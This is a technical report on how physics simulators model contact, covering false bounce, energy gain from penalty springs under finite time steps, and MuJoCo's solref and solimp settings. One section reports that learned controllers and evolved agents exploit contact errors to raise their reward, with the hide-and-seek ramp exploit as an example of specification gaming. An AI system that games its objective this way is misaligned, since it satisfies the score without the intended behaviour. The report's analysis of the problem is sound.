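# How learned controllers exploit soft contact and false bounce in physics simulators

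## What happens in a simulator when two bodies touch?

A physics simulator is a program that computes how bodies move under gravity, motors and contact. Robotics researchers use simulators to train policies, which are learned rules that map what a robot senses to what its motors do. Training takes a great many trials, and running them on real machines is slow and breaks hardware. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) puts the requirement at days or years of simulated time, or billions of calls to the simulator. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 learning methods for robot hands and finds that 54 train by trial and error in simulators that run thousands of scenes in parallel. Abuelsamen writes that this kind of work relies on simulation and scores instead of analysis and proof.

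Contact forces are among the hardest forces to simulate correctly. Real surfaces push back because their atoms repel each other at short range. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can simulate this at the scale of a robot, so contact models imitate the repulsion without modeling its cause. Many simulators let bodies overlap slightly and then push them apart. The push can supply energy or support that no real surface would, and a policy can come to rely on that extra energy or support.

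### One time step

A simulator advances time in jumps, and the length of each jump is called the time step, h. At each step, it first uses the current positions to find pairs of shapes that touch, overlap or nearly touch. For each pair, it records a contact point, a contact normal (the direction perpendicular to the surfaces at that point) and a signed distance, which is positive for a gap and negative for an overlap. The penetration depth is the size of the overlap, measured along the normal.

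Next the program computes a force at each contact. The part along the normal is the normal force. It can push but never pull, since the ground does not hold a robot's foot like glue. The total force on a body, divided by its mass, gives an acceleration, and two updates finish the step:

- new velocity = old velocity + h × acceleration
- new position = old position + h × new velocity

Most simulation frameworks use this scheme, called semi-implicit or symplectic Euler. MuJoCo, a physics engine popular in reinforcement-learning research, follows the same order. The *Computation* chapter of its manual divides a step into 26 stages. The engine finds contacts at stage 8, computes contact forces at stage 22, and moves the bodies at stage 26. With its single-step integrators, it detects contacts only once per step, using the positions before the bodies move.

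Bodies can overlap in a simulator because it checks for contact only once per time step. A foot falling at 2 m/s in a simulator with a 5 ms step moves 10 mm between checks. If the sole is 4 mm above the floor at one check and no force acts on it, it is 6 mm below the floor at the next. The entry depth, which is the penetration depth at the step when the simulator first registers the contact, can be anything from zero to 10 mm in this example, depending on when the checks occur relative to the impact.

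*Blind Dexterity* (2026) trains a humanoid robot with a physics step of 5 ms and a new motor command every fourth step, or 50 commands a second. A foot moving at 2 m/s would travel 40 mm between commands.

A shorter time step reduces the entry depth in proportion but takes more computing time. MuJoCo's manual describes the time step as perhaps the most important parameter a user can adjust. The alternative is to find the exact moment of each collision and end the step there. Such event-driven methods can be more accurate, but Le Lidec and colleagues consider predicting every collision intractable in scenes as complex as those in robotics, and most robot simulators use fixed steps and allow some overlap.

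### One ball, two kinds of floor

A 1 kg ball that hits the floor at 2 m/s has 2 J of kinetic energy. This example ignores gravity during the impact to simplify the arithmetic. Restitution is the ratio of separation speed to approach speed. It is near 0 for a lump of clay and would be 1 for a ball that loses no kinetic energy. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a ball with a restitution of 0.6 keeps 36% of its energy.

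A hard contact model treats both bodies as perfectly rigid. It computes the impulse (force multiplied by the time it acts) that stops them from moving further into each other. Beker and colleagues state the rule in terms of the signed distance d at the start of the step and the velocity v⁺ at its end, counted as positive away from the floor:

d/h + v⁺ ≥ 0

The contact force can be nonzero only if the left side is exactly zero, meaning the ball ends the step on the surface. Suppose the search reports near misses as well as overlaps, and finds the ball 4 mm above the floor. The ball can then move down at no more than 4 mm / 5 ms = 0.8 m/s. The floor slows it to that speed, it lands exactly on the surface, and the next step removes the remaining 0.8 m/s, so the ball neither overlaps the floor nor bounces. To produce a bounce, designers usually add a term that sets the rebound speed to the chosen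 restitution times the approach speed.

Now suppose the search reports only actual overlaps. The ball is already 6 mm deep when the floor first acts on it, so d is −6 mm, and the same rule requires an upward speed of at least 1.2 m/s. The ball returns to the surface and keeps rising. The designer set the restitution to 0, but the effective value is 0.6. This is a false bounce, meaning separation speed that comes from the contact model or its numerical solution and not from the material. The effective restitution equals the entry depth divided by the 10 mm that the ball travels per step, so it can be anywhere between 0 and 1 depending on the starting height. Beker and colleagues warn that clearing an overlap in a single step can cause large corrective velocities and jitter, and many engines spread the correction over several steps to avoid this.

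A soft contact model allows overlap and pushes back according to depth and speed. The simplest version is the penalty spring, a spring and damper that act only while the bodies overlap:

normal force = k × depth + c × speed of approach

Here k is the stiffness, the force per metre of overlap, and c is the damping, the force per unit of speed. Damping adds to the push while the ball sinks and subtracts from it while the ball rises, so the ball loses energy in the bounce. With k = 10,000 N/m and no damping, the ball sinks until the spring holds all its energy. Setting ½ × k × depth² equal to 2 J gives a depth of 20 mm. The ball then leaves at 2 m/s, 31 ms after first touch. With c = 40 N·s/m, it sinks only 15 mm and leaves at about 1.1 m/s, a restitution of 0.57. This value follows from the stiffness, damping and mass together and isn't entered directly, so a 4 kg ball on the same floor has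 a different restitution, about 0.74.

Those figures come from solving the equations exactly, but a simulator only approximates them in finite steps. The approximation is tolerable for a contact that lasts six steps, but most floors are far stiffer than this one. To stop the 1 kg ball within 1 mm, the spring needs a stiffness of 4 million N/m, and the whole bounce lasts 1.6 ms, about a third of one 5 ms step. The simulator then computes the force from a single depth and applies it for the whole step, even though the true depth would have risen and fallen back to zero in that time. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) states that compliant contact laws are numerically stiff and need small time steps.

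Real contact is always somewhat soft. All physical materials deform, as MuJoCo's manual points out, and engineers usually make the parts of a robot that touch the world soft on purpose. The manual still sharply criticizes plain spring-dampers. Their force depends only on position and velocity, not on the other forces acting on the body, so every step introduces an error that later steps have to correct. MuJoCo's own contacts are also soft, but its solver takes the other forces into account.

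Abuelsamen attributes the depth of overlap to the chosen compliance, not to the engine. This is right for a body at rest. The 1 kg ball settles about 1 mm into the 10,000 N/m floor, which is its weight divided by the stiffness. But compliance only partly explains the overlap when a body arrives at speed, because the entry depth depends on speed and time step, and stiffness has no effect until the contact registers.

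### How a search finds the error

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The policy acts in the simulator, a program scores the result with a number called the reward (metres covered per second, say), and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the reward. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) sets out the calculation behind PPO, one of the standard algorithms. For each action, the update multiplies the change to the policy that would make the action more likely by an estimate of how much better than expected things went afterwards. This calculation differentiates the policy but not the physics, so a contact force affects learning only through what the policy observes and the reward that follows. If a numerical error adds as much speed as a well-timed push of the leg, the algorithm gives both the same credit.

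Artificial evolution also produces controllers that exploit flaws in the simulator, but without using calculus. The program copies a population of controllers, sometimes with the bodies they drive, changes the copies at random, and keeps those that score best on a fitness function. For a legged robot, fitness might be the distance it walks before it falls. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected first-hand accounts from researchers in the field and observed that evolution sometimes amplifies minor flaws in the simulated physics. A controller with a mutation that gains a little speed from a flaw leaves more descendants, and later mutations build on that gain.

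*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the wider phenomenon as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates cases where the reward is a poor stand-in for what the designer wanted from cases where the reward is reasonable but the environment permits something it should not. Contact errors mostly belong to the second group, because a designer who rewards a walking robot for speed does want speed, but assumes the robot will reach it by walking. Krakovna and colleagues treat such assumptions about the simulator's physics as part of the task specification, so they place the failure in the specification. They also expect better algorithms to find intricate loopholes that weaker ones would miss.

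Not every exploit in a physics engine involves a contact error. In a hide-and-seek game built in MuJoCo, as retold by Dharna and colleagues, the hiders did exploit a contact error when they learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, which didn't depend on the contact model. It worked because the game let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground.

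MuJoCo is deterministic, so reloading a fully saved state and applying the same commands produces an identical next state on the same version and hardware. A lucky bounce off the floor will therefore recur whenever the state and commands are the same, which helps an optimiser reinforce it.

### What a floor may do with energy

A floor has no motor, so it can't add energy to a foot that presses into it. It can only store energy, return some of it, and turn some into heat. Physicists call such a body passive. MuJoCo's manual uses the word in this sense for joint springs and dampers, and warns that badly chosen damping coefficients inject mechanical energy into the system.

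The rule has a simple form for a floor that stays still and a contact that begins and ends with the bodies apart. Let F be the normal force during a step, and v and v⁺ the contact point's velocities away from the floor before and after it. The work that the normal force does on the body, added up over the contact, must not be positive:

sum of F × h × (v + v⁺)/2 ≤ 0

Averaging the two velocities makes each term match its force's share of the change in kinetic energy. The rule also holds for a robot with motors, because the motors' work is counted separately.

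The false bounce of the 1 kg ball passes this test even though it is wrong. The floor turned a downward velocity of 2 m/s into an upward velocity of 1.2 m/s. That took an impulse of 3.2 N·s at an average velocity of −0.4 m/s, so the floor removed 1.28 J. A floor with a restitution of 0 should have removed all 2 J. If the same ball starts at rest, 6 mm inside the same hard floor, the rule for hard contact again sends it off at 1.2 m/s. The ball gains 0.72 J that nothing supplied, since a hard floor stores no energy. A positive sum therefore proves that something is wrong, but an error can also leave the sum negative, as in the first case.

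A policy can exploit two different faults here, which may look the same on video. The first is numerical error that adds energy, or fails to remove it, where an exact solution of the contact model would not. *Geometric Numerical Integration of Inequality Constrained, Nonsmooth Hamiltonian Systems* (2010) reports that, with some methods, the effective restitution within a single simulation ranged from dissipation to unstable energy growth. For one of these methods, it depended on the step size and the particle's position relative to the boundary. Numerical error can also remove too much energy. In the bouncing-ball tests of *Energy-Controllable Time Integration for Elastodynamic Contact* (2026), a standard integrator with steps of 1/120 s lost so much energy that the ball bounced too little, while another method was stable but could lose or gain energy. *Asynchronous Variational Contact Mechanics*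 (2010) scales the contact force by the chosen restitution as the bodies separate. A restitution of 0 should absorb the whole impact, but integration error still leaves a small speed after the collision.

The other fault is a wrong material, whose springiness or damping is consistent within the model but doesn't match the real surface. The damped 10,000 N/m floor creates no energy, since it takes in 2 J and returns about a third. But if the real floor is concrete, the policy has in effect trained on a sprung mat. It might learn to time its legs to a push that lasts 28 ms, or to land stiff-legged because the mat absorbs the shock, and neither habit would work on concrete. A smaller time step doesn't fix this, because it only simulates the wrong floor more accurately. Whether it fixes a numerical error depends on the contact model. With the penalty spring, the error shrinks with the step because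 the computed bounce approaches the exact one. With the hard floor that clears an overlap in one step, entry depth and the distance travelled per step shrink together, so the false restitution can still be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the ball that starts at rest 6 mm inside that floor, halving the step to 2.5 ms doubles the exit speed to 2.4 m/s.

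## How can a contact spring give back more energy than it took in?

A penalty spring can return more energy than it absorbs when a simulator advances it in finite time steps. If its equations were solved exactly, it could not return more than it absorbed, and with damping it would return less. The size of the error depends on the stiffness, mass, time step and entry depth.

### The bounce without time steps

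Take a ball of mass m that reaches the floor at speed v, and leave gravity out for now. The floor is again a penalty spring with stiffness k and damping c. Two combinations of these constants govern the motion:

- ω = √(k/m), which sets the pace: without damping, the ball spends a time π/ω below the surface.
- ζ = c / (2√(km)), the damping ratio, which is the damping relative to the smallest amount that stops a spring from oscillating.

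For the 1 kg ball on the 10,000 N/m floor, ω is 100 per second, and damping of 40 N·s/m makes ζ equal to 0.2. When ζ is below 1, Newton's second law gives the depth at a time t after first touch:

depth = (v/ω′) × e^(−ζωt) × sin(ω′t), where ω′ = ω√(1−ζ²)

The depth returns to zero at t = π/ω′. If contact lasts until then, the ball leaves with

restitution = exp(−πζ/√(1−ζ²))

The coefficient of restitution is 0.73 at a damping ratio of 0.1 and 0.16 at 0.5. It does not depend on impact speed.

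Many papers on granular materials use this formula, but Schwager and Pöschel, in *Coefficient of restitution and linear dashpot model revisited*, point out a mistake in it. Near the end of the contact the ball is rising quickly through a shallow overlap. The damping term then outweighs the spring term, and the floor pulls the ball down. Schwager and Pöschel instead end the contact when the force falls to zero, slightly before the ball reaches the surface. Bartz (2022), in *Coefficient of restitution of a linear dashpot on a rigid surface*, gives a compact expression for the length of this shorter contact, and with it the restitution becomes

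exp(−2ζ arccos ζ/√(1−ζ²))

A simulator that never lets the normal force go negative follows this formula, and the ball always leaves faster than the older one predicts.

The difference matters most at critical damping, where ζ is 1. The ball still bounces there, although many people read "critically damped" as "no bounce" and the older formula gives a restitution of zero. The depth is v × t × e^(−ωt), and the force reaches zero at t = 2/ω, when the ball is moving up at v × e^(−2), or 13.5% of its arrival speed. More damping reduces the bounce without ending it. For heavy damping, Schwager and Pöschel give a restitution of about 1/(4ζ²).

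Some simulators use a version that bounces more because its damper acts only while the bodies approach. Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of spring in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion via Differentiable Simulation*. The ball loses energy only on the way in, which halves the exponent in the no-pull formula. The table compares the three rules, using numbers calculated from the formulas for this report.

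| Damping ratio | Restitution if the floor can pull | If it cannot pull | If damping acts only on approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

Bartz shows that when gravity is included, restitution depends on impact speed, and below a critical speed the ball stays on the floor. He compared the formulas with data from a 0.5 kg cart that bounced repeatedly on a spring at the foot of a sloping track, and only the versions with gravity reproduced the fall in restitution at low speed. By the same equations, the 1 kg ball would have to hit a critically damped 10,000 N/m floor at more than about 3.2 m/s to leave it. For the same ball, the threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the floor's stiffness, so on a floor 100 times as stiff it is about 0.32 m/s.

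### Energy that nobody paid for

A ball arriving at speed v has an entry depth between zero and vh. It loses no speed before reaching that depth, because the spring has not yet pushed on it.

But the spring's force depends only on depth. At the moment of detection, the spring behaves as if the ball had compressed it to the entry depth, and it holds the corresponding energy, ½ × k × (entry depth)². On a real spring the ball would have paid for that with its own kinetic energy. Dividing the largest possible value, ½k(vh)², by the kinetic energy ½mv² gives

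unpaid energy / kinetic energy ≤ kh²/m = (ωh)²

For the 1 kg ball at 2 m/s with a 5 ms step, ωh is 0.5 on the 10,000 N/m floor. The spring can start with up to 0.5 J that did not come from the ball's 2 J of kinetic energy. On a 57,600 N/m floor, ωh is 1.2 and this extra energy can reach 2.9 J.

Holding each force constant for a whole step is a further error that can add or remove energy, so the ball's net change in energy can differ from this added amount. Finding the net change requires following the simulation step by step.

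### One bounce by hand

The arithmetic in this example is worked here and doesn't come from a published source. Choose units in which the ball's mass, its arrival speed and the time step are all 1, so that it falls one unit of depth per step. Set ωh = 1.2, which makes the stiffness 1.44, and leave out damping and gravity. With downward motion counted as positive, semi-implicit Euler repeats two lines for as long as the depth is above zero:

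- new velocity = old velocity − 1.44 × depth
- new depth = old depth + new velocity

Suppose the simulator first registers the ball at a depth of 1, the deepest possible entry. The first push changes the velocity from 1 to −0.44, and the ball rises to a depth of 0.56. The next push, 1.44 × 0.56 = 0.81, changes the velocity to −1.25. The ball ends that step 0.69 above the floor and leaves with 1.25 times the speed and 55% more energy than it had on arrival.

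With the same floor and ball but an entry depth of 0.45, the velocity falls from 1 to 0.35 and the ball sinks to a depth of 0.80. The next push changes the velocity to −0.80, which carries the ball just clear of the surface. The ball leaves with 36% less energy than it had on entry.

| Entry depth | Depth at the next checks | Exit speed | Exit energy / arrival energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.56, then out | 1.25 | 1.55 |
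| 0.25 | 0.89, 0.25, then out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.80, then out | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | 0.69, then out | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.56, then out | 1.25 | 1.55 |

Between these rows, the exit speed follows two straight lines. It is 1.246 − 0.988 × entry depth up to a depth of 0.449, where the number of pushes drops from three to two, and 0.440 + 0.806 × entry depth after that. The two ends of the table give the same exit speed because they describe the same fall. A ball exactly on the surface at one check feels no spring force, so it is a full unit deep at the next.

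The error is zero when ωh = 1. If the entry depth is a and the entry speed is 1, the first push leaves a velocity of 1 − a and a depth of 1, the second leaves a velocity of −a and a depth of 1 − a, and the third leaves a velocity of −1. The exit speed is exactly 1 for every entry depth because half an oscillation of the computed spring takes exactly three steps. The error is also zero at ωh = √2, where half an oscillation takes exactly two steps.

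### The upper bound

Semi-implicit Euler doesn't conserve the true energy of an undamped spring. While contact lasts, however, it exactly conserves a closely related quantity, where u is the downward velocity:

u² + ω² × depth² − ω²h × u × depth

*Energy conserving schemes for the simulation of musical instrument contact dynamics* (2015) describes how energy oscillates in symplectic schemes, which can distort the amplitude of a system that should lose no energy. In a collision, the ball can enter at one point of that oscillation and leave at another.

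Let s be the entry depth as a fraction of vh. Let r be the height of the ball above the floor at the end of its last push, as a fraction of the distance it moved in that step. Setting the conserved quantity equal at entry and exit gives

(exit speed/v)² = [1 − (ωh)² s(1−s)] / [1 − (ωh)² r(1−r)]

Both s(1−s) and r(1−r) lie between 0 and ¼. The largest conceivable exit speed therefore needs a ball that is exactly on the surface at a check and crosses it again halfway through a step:

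exit speed/v ≤ 1/√(1−(ωh)²/4)

At ωh = 1.2, the upper bound is 1.25 and the lower bound is its reciprocal, 0.80. The best landing in the example reaches 1.246. The next table, also calculated for this report, gives the best landing for several values of ωh.

| ωh | Steps in the exact bounce | Best exit speed | Energy gain | Bound on energy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31 | 1.001 | 0.24% | 0.25% |
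| 0.5 | 6.3 | 1.02 | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 1.11 | 23% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.00 | 0 | 33% |
| 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.25 | 55% | 56% |
| 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.24 | 402% | 426% |

The bound on the energy gain shrinks steadily as the time step gets shorter, but the gain itself can rise. For example, shortening the step so that ωh falls from 1.0 to 0.9 increases the largest possible gain from a landing.

The closest published analysis comes from the discrete element method, which simulates sand and powders as large numbers of rigid particles with soft contacts. Hanley and O'Sullivan (2016), in *Analytical study of the accuracy of discrete element simulations*, compared the energy before and after a single time step. They used velocity-Verlet, an integrator that produces the same positions as semi-implicit Euler for an undamped spring. For two equal spheres that just touch at the start of the step, the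 error is an energy gain of k²v²h⁴/(4m). Their formula for unequal masses, applied to a ball on an immovable floor, gives a gain of (ωh)⁴/4 of the kinetic energy, or 52% at ωh = 1.2. They checked their main formulas against a commercial program, and the discrepancies were at least four orders of magnitude smaller than the energy errors.

Hanley and O'Sullivan also show that a mirror-image unloading step removes exactly the energy that the loading step added. They warn that this cancellation is rarely complete in practice because loading and unloading usually take different numbers of steps. Their analysis assumes that contact begins exactly on a time step. Varying the entry depth, as in the example above, shows how far the cancellation can fail in one bounce.

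### Where the spring becomes unstable

The bound goes to infinity at ωh = 2. *Adhesive wear with a coarse-grained discrete element model* (2022) derives this limit by writing one step of semi-implicit Euler as a matrix that multiplies position and velocity. When ωh is at most 2, both eigenvalues have magnitude 1 and the ball oscillates. Above 2, one eigenvalue exceeds 1 in magnitude and the motion grows at every step.

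With a 5 ms step, the 1 kg ball reaches this limit at a stiffness of 160,000 N/m. Stopping the ball within 1 mm when it arrives at 2 m/s takes a stiffness of 4 million N/m, which makes ωh 10. If the simulator first registers contact when the ball is 10 mm into the floor, the force is 40,000 N. Over one 5 ms step, that force sends the ball back up at 198 m/s. Some engines would prevent this by capping the push-out velocity, the speed they give overlapping bodies to separate them.

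Stability depends on mass as much as stiffness. With a 5 ms timestep, a 1 kg ball on the 10,000 N/m floor is well within the stability limit, but a 100 g ball has an ωh of 1.6, and anything lighter than 62.5 g is past the limit. A robot's toe may therefore get much worse contact than its trunk on the same ground, depending on how much of the leg's mass resists the impact.

Burns and Hanley (2016) observe in *Establishing stable time-steps for DEM simulations of non-collinear planar collisions* that the usual estimates of a stable step rest on many assumptions, so users apply large safety factors. A safety factor chosen for stability may still be too small for accuracy. For example, the contact at ωh = 1.2 is well inside the stable range but can return 55% too much energy.

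### Random landings and chosen landings

If nothing controls the entry depth, gains and losses mostly cancel. When ωh = 1.2 and entry depths are spread evenly from 0 to vh, the exit speed averages 2.4% above the arrival speed, and the energy averages 6.6% higher. Ten random bounces in a row typically multiply the energy by about 1.4.

De Klerk, Shire and colleagues (2021), in *A Variational Integrator for the Discrete Element Method*, ran a similar test without a controller, at much finer time steps. They bounced an undamped particle between two penalty walls 250 times, with about 32 time steps per collision. The energy stayed bounded with velocity-Verlet, and it fell by about 0.1% over the whole run with their proposed integrator. This is consistent with the bound above, which allows at most 0.25% per bounce at that step size. The test did not include coarse steps or a controller that selects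 the landings.

A controller that can adjust its landing can aim for the entry depths that add energy, rather than getting the average over all depths. Ten landings at the best entry depth would multiply the energy by about 82. Gaining energy doesn't require extreme precision. At 2 m/s with a 5 ms time step, the entry depth ranges over 10 mm, and the ball leaves faster than it arrived for a little over half of that range. To gain at least 20% in speed, it must enter within the first 0.5 mm or the last 0.6 mm, which would happen by chance about one time in ten.

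Slight changes in how far a policy bends a leg, or when it pushes off, shift the foot's height at the next check, so trial and error can find that window. A machine that touches the ground many times a second, like the vibrating soft creatures produced by some evolutionary searches, has more chances to gain energy this way.

The effect could be smaller for a real foot than for this ball, because a foot may stay on the ground for many time steps, several points may touch at once, and the motors push throughout. The 55% is a limit calculated for one undamped bounce at one setting, and no published measurement of a walking policy supports it.

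### How much damping removes the gain

Most contact springs have some damping, which Schwarke and colleagues call crucial for stabilizing their simulation. The figures below, also calculated for this report, are for the ball at ωh = 1.2 with a damper added. The simulator computes the damping force from the speed at the start of the step, and the floor can push the ball but not pull it.

| Damping ratio | Restitution of the exact spring | Lowest simulated | Highest simulated |
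|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.64 |

A damping ratio of 0.01 is enough to bring the average exit speed of random landings just below the arrival speed, but the best landing still gains 22% in speed, or 50% in energy. Someone who tested the floor by dropping balls from random heights and looked only at the average would not notice the problem.

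At damping ratios between about 0.1 and 0.23, no body leaves the floor faster than it landed, and every bounce would pass the energy test for a passive floor. A controller can still benefit from timing its landings, because at a damping ratio of 0.1 a well-timed landing preserves 98% of the body's speed instead of the 74% it should.

Beyond that range, more damping makes the best landing worse. At a damping ratio of 0.5, the damper's first push alone is 1.2 times what it takes to stop the ball. An exact damper would push less as the ball slowed, but the simulator holds the initial force for the whole step, which throws the ball back. Damping also lowers the stability limit from ωh = 2 to 2(√(1+ζ²) − ζ), which is 1.24 at a damping ratio of 0.5. The contact in the last row is still below this limit.

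Published results are consistent with this. Hanley and O'Sullivan found that viscous damping increases the energy error of a loading step. De Klerk and colleagues simulated a damped collision with about 3.2 steps per contact (ωh near 1), and every integrator they tried got the energy loss wrong. With 16 steps, their second-order method and velocity-Verlet agreed well. Burns, Piiroinen and Hanley (2019) treated a collision as a repeated mapping from one step to the next to work out how damping and impact speed change the critical time step. They used a Hertzian contact, whose stiffness grows with depth, so the critical time step depends on impact speed, which it doesn't for the linear spring.

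### Smaller steps and other remedies

For the linear spring, Hanley and O'Sullivan calculate that halving the time step cuts the error in one loading step by a factor of 16. The simulation then needs twice as many steps, so they estimate the accumulated error falls by a factor of about 8. They add that users of large simulations tend to treat accuracy as secondary and take the longest step they can.

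Stiffer contacts require more computation, since keeping ωh constant while making the floor 100 times stiffer takes a step one tenth as long. *Asynchronous Variational Contact Mechanics* reduces this computation by layering penalty springs of increasing stiffness and giving each its own time step, so that only the stiffest need very short ones. *The semi-explicit nonsmooth Newmark time integrator for robust unilateral contact* (2026) replaces the penalty spring with a solver that enforces the contact condition directly. In the paper's tests, each step took about five times as long to compute, but the method tolerated much longer steps and finished sooner. The penalty method's energy error in those tests levelled off between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ as the steps got shorter, and stiffer springs gave larger errors.

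Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, shorten the time step only when the estimated error is too large, which is mostly during impacts. In their toy example, which closely resembles the ball above, a point mass moves without gravity and hits a lightly damped penalty floor, with its motion computed by semi-implicit Euler. As they varied the starting height, the mass's distance from a target after a fixed number of steps oscillated, and shorter steps reduced the oscillation. They saw similar oscillations when they threw simple shapes onto a surface in MuJoCo XLA, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, at its default step of 2 ms. For a bouncing cube, adaptive steps cut the error by several orders of magnitude with the same amount of computation.

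Paulus and colleagues call MuJoCo a penalty-based simulator, but *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) classifies it as a relaxed optimization model that is not interchangeable with a spring-damper law. The oscillations show that MuJoCo's contacts are also sensitive to where a body is at each time step. However, the exit speeds and damping thresholds calculated here are for the plain penalty spring, and MuJoCo's settings need a separate calculation.

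## What do MuJoCo's contact settings control?

A user tunes MuJoCo's contacts with two lists of numbers, solref and solimp. Solref sets the reference acceleration, which is the target acceleration for removing overlap. Solimp sets the impedance, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how fully the contact applies that acceleration. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* describes an engine that follows the same convention, and Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* describes one that converts its own stiffness and damping into solref.

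### A blend of two accelerations

Take a single frictionless contact and consider only motion along its normal. Let r be the signed distance between the surfaces and v the speed at which they separate. The reference acceleration comes from a spring and a damper:

a_ref = −b v − k r

MuJoCo also works out a₀, the acceleration the body would have if the contact supplied no force. It includes gravity and whatever the motors are doing. MuJoCo's *Modeling* chapter gives the result as a blend of the two, with d as the impedance:

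a = d × a_ref + (1 − d) × a₀

When d is near 1, the body accelerates at nearly the contact's reference acceleration, and as d approaches 0, it moves almost as if there were no contact. This blend is exact for a single contact if the engine uses the body's exact inertia, and approximate otherwise.

For a body of mass m, the contact force is whatever makes up the difference between a and a₀:

force = m × d × (a_ref − a₀)

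The force can't be negative, so the contact pushes only while a_ref is greater than a₀. (Since version 3.11.0, released in July 2026, a user can also make a surface adhesive, and then it can pull.)

Writing the blend in terms of depth shows how this differs from a penalty spring:

a = −(d b) × v + (d k) × depth + (1 − d) × a₀

The first two terms are an ordinary damper and spring. The last term, which a plain spring-damper lacks, cancels a fraction d of the load on the body as soon as contact is detected, before the spring has compressed. At d = 0.95, the spring carries only the remaining 5%.

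MuJoCo's k also has units of acceleration per metre instead of force per metre, so a heavier body automatically gets a stiffer floor.

### The five solimp numbers

The impedance can vary with depth, and solimp describes the curve. Its defaults are 0.9, 0.95, 0.001, 0.5 and 2:

- d₀ (0.9) is the impedance at the surface.
- d_width (0.95) is the impedance at a depth of one width and anywhere deeper.
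- width (0.001) is the distance over which the impedance changes, here 1 mm.
- midpoint (0.5) places the bend in the S-shaped curve between the two values, as a fraction of the width.
- power (2) sets how sharply the curve bends. A power of 1 gives a straight line.

With the defaults, d is 0.925 at a depth of 0.5 mm and stays at 0.95 at 1 mm and beyond. MuJoCo clamps d between 0.0001 and 0.9999, so no contact is completely hard or completely absent. Researchers who need smooth derivatives can set d₀ to 0, which makes the contact fade in gradually.

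### The two solref formats

The default format takes two positive numbers, a time constant and a damping ratio, with defaults of 0.02 s and 1. MuJoCo converts them like this:

- b = 2 / (d_width × timeconst)
- k = d(r) / (d_width² × timeconst² × dampratio²)

The time constant is 1 divided by the product of the spring's natural frequency and its damping ratio. The impedance d appears in these formulas because the blend multiplies b and k by d again. MuJoCo's developers chose the scaling so that the damping ratio stays the same at every depth, while the contact responds more slowly where d is lower.

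Two negative numbers select the direct format, −stiffness and −damping:

- b = damping / d_width
- k = stiffness × d(r) / d_width²

The default of 0.02 and 1 is equivalent to −2500 and −100 in the direct format. MuJoCo's developers recommend this format for system identification, which means fitting a simulator's parameters to measurements of a real machine. It also allows perfectly elastic collisions, with damping set to 0. In Newton, however, the converter uses 0.02 and 1 if either stiffness or damping is zero, so a user who sets damping to zero to get an undamped floor gets a critically damped one.

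Each of the two shapes in a contact has its own settings, which MuJoCo averages by default. If a user gives a foot a time constant of 0.004 s and leaves the floor at 0.02 s, the contact uses 0.012 s and is only a ninth as stiff as intended. If the foot has a higher priority than the floor, MuJoCo uses only the foot's settings. If either shape uses the direct format, MuJoCo compares the two shapes' values for each setting and uses the smaller one instead. Direct-format values are negative, so the contact gets the larger stiffness and the larger damping, and a bouncy foot stops bouncing on a heavily damped floor.

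### A landing on the default floor

By default, b is 105 per second and, at penetrations deeper than one millimetre, k is 2,632 per second squared. Multiplying these by an impedance of 0.95 gives the body an effective damping of 100 and stiffness of 2,500.

At rest, the acceleration and velocity are both zero, and the spring carries the part of the load that the contact hasn't cancelled. If d is constant, the depth is

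resting depth = |a₀| × (1 − d) × timeconst² × dampratio²

For a body under gravity alone with d = 0.9, this formula gives a depth of 0.39 mm. The full solimp curve changes it slightly, to 0.37 mm. Mass doesn't appear in the formula, so a 100 g toy and a 50 kg robot each sink to the same depth on a single contact.

A body's mass doesn't affect how deep it settles into the floor under gravity, which accelerates all bodies equally, but it does when a motor adds a fixed force. If a leg presses down with an extra 100 N, a 1 kg foot settles 2.2 mm deep and a 10 kg foot 0.57 mm.

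A landing goes much deeper. Take a body that arrives at 1 m/s with no motors acting on it, and treat d as 0.95 throughout. The spring is critically damped with a natural frequency of 50 per second, and the body reaches its lowest point after 20 ms:

greatest depth ≈ speed × timeconst / e = 1 × 0.02 / 2.718 = 7.4 mm

Those solutions are exact, but with MuJoCo's default 2 ms step, the greatest depth is between about 6 and 7.5 mm, depending on the entry depth. The force peaks at first contact, at more than ten times the body's weight, because the damper responds to speed immediately. On a real elastic surface, the force would build up from zero as the surface compressed.

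The default floor is therefore much stiffer under a steady load than under an impact. For a 1 kg body, the stiffness is 2,500/(1 − 0.95), or 50,000 N/m, under a steady push, but only 2,500 N/m, with damping, during a landing. Judging the floor only by how far a robot sinks while standing would overestimate its stiffness during a landing by a factor of 20.

### When the contact ends

Contact force stops when the reference acceleration falls to a₀, which can happen while the body is still below the surface. For a passive body, a₀ is −9.81 m/s². After a 1 m/s landing, the body rises so slowly that the reference acceleration never gets that low. The force therefore continues, and the body settles at its resting depth without bouncing.

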